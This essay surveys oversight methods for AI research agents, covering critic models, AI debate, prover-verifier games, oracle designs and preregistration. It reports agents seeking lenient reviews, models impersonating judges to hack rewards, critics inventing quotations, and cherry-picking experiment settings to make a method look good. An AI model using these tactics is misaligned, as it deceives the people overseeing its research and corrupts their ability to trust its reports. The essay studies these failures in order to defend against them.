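When the judge had the documents, it rated every misleading adviser as more manipulative than the honest one, although the gap was small for the subtle adviser. Without the documents, it rated the honest adviser as the most manipulative of the four. The honest adviser had to argue firmly for one explanation, which may have looked one-sided to a judge that could not see how well the evidence supported that explanation.

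This preliminary result comes from a single question, with 20 responses from each adviser, and the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) played both adviser and judge, so the exact ratings shouldn't be taken seriously. But the reversal is a good reason not to let a critic judge a report by its tone.

### When two critics miss the same faults

A laboratory could add a second critic to catch what the first one misses. This helps less if the two have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

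Suppose each critic misses a share *m* of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability *m*². If their misses have correlation *ρ*, the probability is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

The extra term comes from the definition of correlation. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each critic's result then has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*), and multiplying this by *ρ* gives the amount by which joint misses exceed *m*². If each critic misses 20% of faults, the results are:

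| Correlation between misses | Faults both critics miss | Share of the first critic's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Of 800 wrong proposals, each containing one fault, two independent critics would let 32 through. If the critics' misses had a correlation of 0.6, they would let about 109 through.

A weaker critic can therefore be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the second critic misses 30% of faults instead of 20%, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first critic's. About 7.8% of faults would then get past both critics, using the general version of the formula, which allows for different miss rates. With two critics that each miss 20% and have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 13.6%.

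In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because accurate models agree often just by both being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. An older measure subtracts this from the observed agreement and divides the difference by 100% − 82%, or 18%. If the models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score is (91 − 82) / 18, or 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, this score equals the *ρ* in the formula above.

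Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by taking account of the probability each model gives to each possible answer. They then asked nine models to judge whether other models' answers to difficult questions were right, without showing them the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

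Judge models gave higher marks to models similar to themselves even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The control was needed because better answers get better marks, and more accurate models may also resemble the judge more. The effect extended beyond models from the same family, so using a critic from another company does not guarantee that its mistakes will be different.

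Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If this continues, a second critic will add less just as laboratories come to rely more on critics. The study used exam-style questions and models released by early 2025, so a laboratory would have to measure for itself how correlated two current critics' mistakes are when they review alignment research.

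### Putting a critic to work

These findings suggest that someone other than the agent being reviewed should commission the critic and write its instructions, since Greenblatt's agents sometimes asked for gentle reviews of their own work. A fixed program could do this. The agent also should not be able to choose the critic, edit its instructions or keep asking for reviews until it gets a favourable one.

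The critic should read the raw logs, code and data before it sees the author's write-up. Levy and colleagues' judge needed the documents to recognise misleading advice, and Greenblatt's reviewers believed write-ups that claimed achievements that weren't real. None of these studies compared different reading orders, so it is an inference that reading the logs first is better. A laboratory could test this with little extra work by having the critic record its findings before it opens the write-up, then checking which findings it drops afterwards and whether it was right to drop them. The system that runs the experiments should record the logs, because an agent that writes its own logs can leave things out of them, just as it can in a write-up.

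The critic's instructions also need to name the faults to look for. Greenblatt's reviewers missed a lot of cheating without specific guidance, so "Does the report omit any completed runs?" is a better instruction than "review this carefully". A list of known faults won't cover new kinds, so a second critic could have broader instructions. Warnings must also affect the decision. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a paper with an integrity warning only if a senior reviewer overrides the warning. In a laboratory, that reviewer could check the objection against the logs.

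Finally, the laboratory should test its critics on planted errors, as McAleese et al. and Dycke and Gurevych did, and include sound work to count false alarms. Without the sound work, a critic could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. If a critic catches all of 60 planted errors, the rule of thumb for test results puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at 5%, though only for errors like the planted ones. A poor score is more informative than a good one, because a critic that misses simple planted errors will probably miss subtler real ones.

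The same test can show how much a second critic adds. Two critics that each miss 10 of 50 planted errors should have about two misses in common if their misses are independent. If they have seven in common, the estimated correlation is about 0.6, and the laboratory would probably gain more from looking for a different kind of critic than from adding a third one like them.

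## Does making AI systems argue against each other favour the truth?

A critic model's objection may itself have a flaw that the person reading it can't see. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed letting another AI answer the objection and the critic reply, until the two disagree about something simple enough for a person to judge. The basic game has five steps:

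1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most true and useful things.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters don't list every point for and against each place. If both argue well, the single line of argument they follow is evidence about the ones they skipped, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

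The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater does best by telling the truth, and training it to win also trains it to be honest. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

They also proved a result about an idealised debate judged by a simple program. Such a program can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct solution is quick to verify, by checking a proposed solution. With two perfect debaters, it could settle every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes working out who wins a board game under perfect play. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of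 computation, even if its opponent uses exponentially more.

### From a disputed result to one line of a log

Suppose agent A reports that its training method cut a model's rate of lying from 20% to 5%. The test logged 4,096 conversations, one per line, and A counts 205 lies. A's opponent, B, counts 614, or 15%. Recognising a lie takes some judgement, and nobody has time to read the whole log.

A has to say how many of its 205 lies fall in each half of the log. If its total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong too, and B disputes a half with a wrong count. A then splits that half, and they continue in the same way.

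| Lines in dispute | Lies according to A | Lies according to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 205 | 614 |
| 2,049 to 4,096 | 95 | 301 |
| 2,049 to 3,072 | 60 | 152 |
| … | … | … |
| 2,713 | 0 | 1 |

Each round halves the disputed part, so 12 rounds reduce 4,096 lines to one, and 20 would be enough for a million. The judge reads line 2,713, where the model told a customer that a refund had gone through although its own records showed it hadn't. She rules for B without having followed either side's account of the experiment.

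Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. They point out that debate works only if debaters cannot falsify the evidence they reveal, so here the system that ran the experiment would have to write the log. B also has to know which half is wrong.

The ruling proves only that A's count is wrong, and B's could also be wrong. A would lose in the same way if it had honestly misread one conversation. A would be safer claiming "at most 10%", because it could then count every doubtful conversation as a lie. The procedure also works only for claims that divide into parts. Checking a line of the log cannot show whether a lower rate of lying on this test means that the model will be honest after release.

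### One AI arguing alone

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. The head of a research team who reads an agent's report and asks it follow-up questions is therefore relying on consultancy.

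Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared debate with consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. The AI debaters and consultants could read the story, but the judges couldn't. The judges chose between two answers after three rounds of argument, and a program marked which quotations came from the story. The researchers limited each transcript to 900 words so that neither method could gain an advantage by saying more.

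| | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AI systems more persuasive. They had each one write up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the version most likely to win over a judge. Model judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Debaters gained more from the extra skill when defending the correct answer.

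This is the best evidence that debate can put persuasive ability to good use, but the verified quotations probably explain much of the result. A debater with the right answer could look for a passage that proved it, and its opponent couldn't invent one in reply. The experiment also made consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real agent usually argues for what it believes it has found.

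*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. All the judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When only the debaters could read a source text, judges also did better with debate than when they answered alone, but not better than when they could read the text themselves. On the other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all compared with answering alone.

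In another version of the experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a research agent works. When it argued without an opponent, judges were just as convinced when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the first AI was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. This suits a laboratory that worries more about accepting bad results than about rejecting good ones.

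### Human judges and current models

Most of the judges in these experiments were models, and the debaters were models that companies have long replaced. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people with differing prior beliefs judge claims about COVID-19. After a debate, these people were right 70.1% of the time, while model judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

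In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters and consultants ran on Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is not impressive, since guessing would score 50%. The published percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group, which gives a 95% range of about 47% to 68% for the final accuracy. These judges read a few hundred words from each side and, unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, had no verified quotations.

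Combining separate verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate added nothing. A laboratory that uses several judges should probably have them rule separately.

Weaker AI judges benefited from debate much less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A laboratory that replaces human judges with cheaper models can't assume those models will benefit from debate in the same way.

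Style can also sway people in a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or heavy reliance on a first impression. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 judges, the rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever side was right.

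The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure reflects what selected tactics can do, not what debaters would do by default. It is still a fair warning, because training debaters to win also selects tactics that work on judges. The researchers report a larger effect from speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This result is much less certain, because each story used only one speaking order and each order had only two stories, so one pair may have been harder to judge.

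Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The judges who cited evidence may have been better judges anyway, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to name the evidence they rely on makes them more accurate.

These results cast some doubt on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which tested one-sided conversations, also casts some doubt on it. When people were unsure of the answer, models arguing for a falsehood were as persuasive as models arguing for the truth. Falsehoods did relatively worse with people who were already confident in the truth. A debate at least lets the truthful side reply, but judges in alignment research will often be unsure, which is why they need help.

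### Debaters that learn to win

Some recent experiments use a simpler form of debate, in which one AI proposes an answer and a critic attacks or supports it before a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five combinations of debater and judge on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic clearly helped in three combinations, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

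In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking with a critic than without one. For one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. It summarised the arguments instead.

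Debates that stopped after the opening statements led to the same verdict as full debates 94–99% of the time, so further rounds added almost nothing. On tasks like these, a laboratory may get most of the benefit from a single independent critique, at a lower cost.

Rebuttals may matter more once training has taught the critic to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. When the model faced the judge alone, it learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

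The researchers then trained the same model to play both solver and critic. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model rewarded for matching the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the two extra points because, on research tasks without known answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

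The critic also learned some bad tactics. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable, although the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They note that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

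These studies suggest that debate reduces reliance on persuasion mainly when the argument leads the judge to something she can check. Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations, and Elasky and colleagues' better judges could test an objection against the problem in front of them. Carro and colleagues' judges had to rely mostly on the debaters' word, and their accuracy was not far above chance. The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove the point, but it is consistent with how debate should work. A judge needs little persuading if the last disagreement is about a line in a log, but if it is about what an experiment implies for a future model, she may side with whichever debater is more persuasive.

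### Errors that neither side can find

Opponents can also fail to find an error that they know exists. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano found ways to block several dishonest tactics, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant, but they couldn't fix what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater splits a false claim into so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one.

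In their recipe for such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong and ten of these claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about one in 1,000. The argument almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater who built it doesn't know which step is false.

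Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime, although nobody has publicly found its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X*, then argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. One of these steps must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. In the physics debates, however, they saw no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

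In both cases, the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where. Checking steps at random helps only with some arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and a single wrong one ruins it, ten checks have a 1% chance of finding that step. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, ten checks will find a wrong step at least 65% of the time, and 30 checks 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify only arguments that are small enough or robust enough for this kind of search. An argument that a model is safe because none of its 1,000 components does anything harmful would be neither small enough nor robust enough.

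AI systems can't always avoid the problem by writing shorter arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short for an AI but far too long to write out in steps simple enough for a person to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, splits its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true, rather than having to find the false step. The prover has to challenge one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

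Suppose one step of a 100-step argument is false, and no feasible computation could tell which. The estimator gives every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't find a step where this is a bad estimate, because any step it picks will be true about 99 times in 100. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. This is too low to support the conclusion, so the estimator defeats the argument without finding the false step.

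A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument by assigning a probability of 99% to each of 100 true steps. The judge would struggle to tell 99% from 100%. The proof that an honest prover can win therefore assumes that the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is not stable, but it would be if any 90 were enough. If the steps were independent and each had a 99% chance of being true, the chance of that argument failing would be less than one in 100 million.

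The method therefore protects the judge from obfuscated falsehoods but may reject true claims that have only fragile arguments. It isn't clear how many important claims in alignment research have stable arguments. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

### Training solutions to be checkable

Developers can also train an AI to write answers that a weaker system can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. They repeatedly trained three models:

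- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
- A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept.
- A "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that would fool it.

The sneaky prover's attempts gave the verifier difficult examples to learn from. During training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The improvement in people's judgements was not guaranteed, because the provers had trained against a small model rather than against people.

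Training a model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, while training it to be checkable as well gave up some of the gain in accuracy. A laboratory might accept that loss of accuracy in research results, because an agent whose mistakes people can see may be more useful than a slightly more capable one whose mistakes they accept.

The method needs known answers to train the verifier, so it doesn't directly apply to tasks where the right answer is unclear. It also produces a sneaky prover that is good at deceiving people, who became less accurate at judging its solutions as training went on. Developers would have to keep that model out of use and make sure the helpful prover hadn't picked up the same skills.

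### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute set out what a company would have to show before relying on debate. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims:

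- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
- The company uses the agent in a way that can tolerate some errors.

The experiments mainly address the second claim, and they only partly support it. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study shows that debate can keep an AI judge reliable during training in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to bluff. Obfuscated arguments also threaten that claim, because a dishonest agent could win with an argument that nobody can refute.

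The first claim is hard to establish if the agent is scheming. Training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, so an agent that deliberately avoids certain strategies may never learn to play well. The sketch therefore assumes developers can guarantee enough exploration. The third claim requires training to continue after release, because the agent will meet new kinds of work. Buhl and colleagues judge that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

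The fourth claim depends more on the company than on the agent. Debate might make an agent honest on average, but the company could still release a dangerous system because of a single false result. The company would therefore need other evidence before deciding whether to release a system.

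## What if the AI may propose experiments but not draw conclusions?

Critics and debates give the person who decides more arguments to weigh. A laboratory could instead give her fewer, by letting an agent propose experiments but not say what the results mean. The rule works in four steps:

1. The agent describes an experiment and records a prediction, which the laboratory keeps sealed.
2. People fix the analysis before any data exist. They choose the test settings and the number of measurements, and write down which result would count as support.
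3. The experiment runs, and the system that runs it logs everything.
4. People read the data and record their own conclusion. Only then do they open the prediction or let an AI comment.

Suppose an agent proposes training a model on examples of correcting its own false statements, and predicts that the model's rate of lying will fall from 20% to 12%. People decide to test the original and the trained model on 400 conversations each, and to count a fall of at least 5 percentage points as support. They will see such a fall about 4% of the time if the training does nothing, and nearly 90% of the time if it works as predicted.

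With only 50 conversations for each model, a useless method would pass 27% of the time and a working one about two thirds of the time. In the earlier example, where 20% of an agent's proposals are correct, an accepted proposal would have roughly an 85% chance of being correct with 400 conversations and a 38% chance with 50. People should therefore choose the number of conversations in advance, because an agent that could decide when to stop counting could stop when the result looked best.

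In an ordinary report, the agent chooses which data to show, how to analyse them and what they mean, and it can mislead the reader at each point. If the agent may only propose experiments, the researcher's conclusion depends on whether a count fell by the agreed amount, which no explanation can change. A well-written proposal may still persuade people to run a poor experiment, but that mostly wastes computing time. The rule limits what the agent can tell people about the count, and researchers can check whether the count is right by rerunning the code and using held-out tests.

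### Oracles with nothing to gain from persuading

Some of the theory behind this rule comes from work on oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) examines how people could get useful answers from an oracle that would manipulate them if it benefited from doing so. It makes the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that the oracle would give that answer if it could. The paper proposes two designs.

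The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is called an erasure. An automatic scorer then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

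where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if the oracle gets the best average score by giving its honest expectation. One example is minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an oracle that reports 70% loses 0.21 on average under this rule, while one that claims certainty loses 0.30. Exaggerating its confidence to impress a reader would only cost it points.

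Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Investors and customers reacted to published predictions, so that a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. An oracle rewarded for matching the profit after publication would do best by predicting 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, the profit the company would earn if nobody saw the prediction.

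Predictions can be self-fulfilling in research too. If an agent announces that an experiment will succeed, people may look harder for signs of success. Sealing the prediction until people have recorded their own interpretation of the results takes little effort and provides some of the counterfactual oracle's protection.

The full design is more demanding. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the laboratory must still run the experiment after an erasure, or the oracle will have no reason to be accurate. The laboratory also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer. All these versions assume that the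 AI pursues exactly the reward its designers specified, which nobody can currently guarantee for a language model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a fixed list of answers that people consider safe. Choosing one of 1,000 listed experiments conveys at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. That is too little to make an argument, since a page of English text carries something like 3,000 bits, at about one bit per letter.

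The limit applies only if people write the list. If the agent can describe its proposal in free text, it can also argue for it. As a compromise, a laboratory could give the agent a form on which it picks one of 8 models, one of 16 datasets and one of 8 training methods. That gives 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits, and some may be experiments nobody had thought of.

Small messages can also add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking two oracles for 5 bits each because people aren't sure that a 10-bit answer is safe. If people can't check the first answer before they get the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. People should therefore check and reward each answer separately. A research agent that makes a hundred choices in a row and plans for their combined effect would not meet that condition.

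### Who should choose the test settings

The main weakness of the rule is that an AI can mislead people through its choice of experiments, even if every result is true. Suppose a safety method works in 60 of 100 settings, where a setting is a particular combination of model, language and task. Someone who wants the method to look good, and knows where it works, can propose five settings in which it succeeds. There are more than five million ways to do this. If chance picks the five settings, the probability that all of them succeed is

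(60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96),

or about 7%.

| Settings in which the method works | Chance that five random settings all succeed | Chance that ten random settings all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 7% | 0.4% |
| 80 of 100 | 32% | 10% |
| 95 of 100 | 77% | 58% |

In every row, a well-informed advocate could show ten successes out of ten. Rerunning those experiments would not expose the problem, because they would succeed again.

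The advocate doesn't need perfect knowledge. If it can pick five settings that each have a 90% chance of success, all five will succeed 59% of the time. It also doesn't need to intend deception, because an agent that has learned which experiments please its reviewers may propose more of them.

Limiting the agent to a few bits doesn't solve this. If it could choose among 16 random groups of five settings, which takes 4 bits, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one group contained only successes. A 10-bit limit rules out a persuasive essay but still gives the agent more than enough bits to make a biased selection.

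So people, or chance, should choose the test settings. If the settings are drawn at random, people should write the list they are drawn from, because the agent could leave settings off its own list. The draw should take place after the agent has fixed its method, so that the agent can't tailor the method to the chosen settings.

Choosing settings at random can miss rare failures. If a method fails dangerously in 2 of 100 settings, five random draws have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Random draws fairly estimate how often the method works, but people should add the settings where a failure would do the most harm.

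Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a similar use of chance for judging an oracle AI's research ideas. People would fund the project the AI recommends and a random one from the same list, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice turned out. A single pair would be weak evidence, but if the AI's choice did better in 15 of 20 pairs, luck alone would produce a result at least that good only about 2% of the time. The people who compare the projects should not know which one the AI picked.

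### What psychologists learned from fixing the plan first

Psychologists have tried a similar rule on their own research. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question, the method and the planned analysis before the researchers collect data, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Reviewers of an ordinary study read the finished paper, so they can see whether the results came out as hoped.

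*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology studies. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary studies but only 44% of the registered reports.

The format may not explain all of that gap. Nobody assigned studies to a format at random, and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues say only that less selective publishing and fewer false positives are a plausible factor.

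Parapsychology provides similar evidence. It is a useful test case because most scientists think there is nothing to find, so its positive results are probably false. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* introduced an early form of registered reports in the mid-1970s. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compared seventeen years of the journal's registered and unregistered papers and found circumstantial evidence that the format reduced questionable research practices.

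Writing down a plan may not be enough. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, but no journal commits to publishing the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and did not find the expected lower rate of positive results in the preregistered ones. Two earlier comparisons it cites did find lower rates (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both samples included registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing before the results are known. This suggests, but does not prove, that a plan works better when someone else examines it and when acceptance doesn't depend on the outcome. Under the proposals-only rule, people rather than the agent should therefore set the analysis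 plan.

The general lesson probably applies to AI agents too, because a fixed plan leaves any researcher fewer ways to make a result look better after seeing it. But the size of the effect does not carry over, because the 96% figure is the share of results that were positive, not the share that were wrong, and it reflects journals and careers that have no close equivalent for an agent.

Agents can also get around the rule in a way that most psychologists can't. Repeating a study on people takes weeks or months, but an agent may be able to run a 30-minute training experiment in private and then "predict" the result it has already seen. Chen and colleagues froze each agent's paper before the agent saw its results. A laboratory that relies on these predictions should also log all the computing an agent uses, so that people can check whether it ran the experiment beforehand.

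### Reasonable ideas and bad conclusions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work as a conference referee would.

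The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But both reviewers rejected the results. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1 out of 6.

The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents then abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. In the personality project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after about five. In the detection project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

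The personality project also shows how the choice of settings can mislead even when no one is dishonest. The agent built its main results on five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical). The reviewer, David Africa, thought the traits looked hand-picked, and noted that the results did not hold up when the agent expanded the set to ten. If people had drawn the traits from an established list, the problem might have appeared much earlier.

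Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Nguyen praised the honesty of the paper he rejected. The AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The agents were honest but still drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support, which is the kind of error the proposals-only rule should help with.

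The study only partly supports the rule. The reviewers criticised the agents' datasets and experiments as well as their conclusions, so people would have had to redesign much of the work before running it. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't test the rule, since the agents worked alone from start to finish. The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers had already answered these in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A further run of the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

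People would also have to choose well among the agents' proposals. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about after discussing them with a colleague.

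Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal seemed clearly better. Human experts picked the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time, and AI models between 41% and 60%, so another model is not yet a good substitute for an expert in making the choice. These figures measure agreement with experienced researchers, not whether a proposal would have produced useful results. But if experts are this unsure, a skilful pitch could easily determine which experiment they run. Short proposals in a standard format, with no room for advocacy, would reduce that influence.

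### Other ways to divide the work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes almost the reverse arrangement. Its "Scientist AI" would draw conclusions but not act on them. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals in the world. Like the counterfactual oracle, it is supposed to be trustworthy because it has nothing to gain from how people use its answers.

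Which of the two approaches is better depends on whether developers can verify that a trained system has no such goals. If they can, a ban on conclusions would discard a Scientist AI's most valuable output. If they can't, people need to check its probabilities as they would any other claims. A laboratory could use both ideas by having the system record a probability for each possible result before an experiment and scoring those probabilities afterward. A long record of good forecasts would be a reason to trust the system's predictions about similar experiments, but a weaker reason to trust its answers to questions that no experiment has settled.

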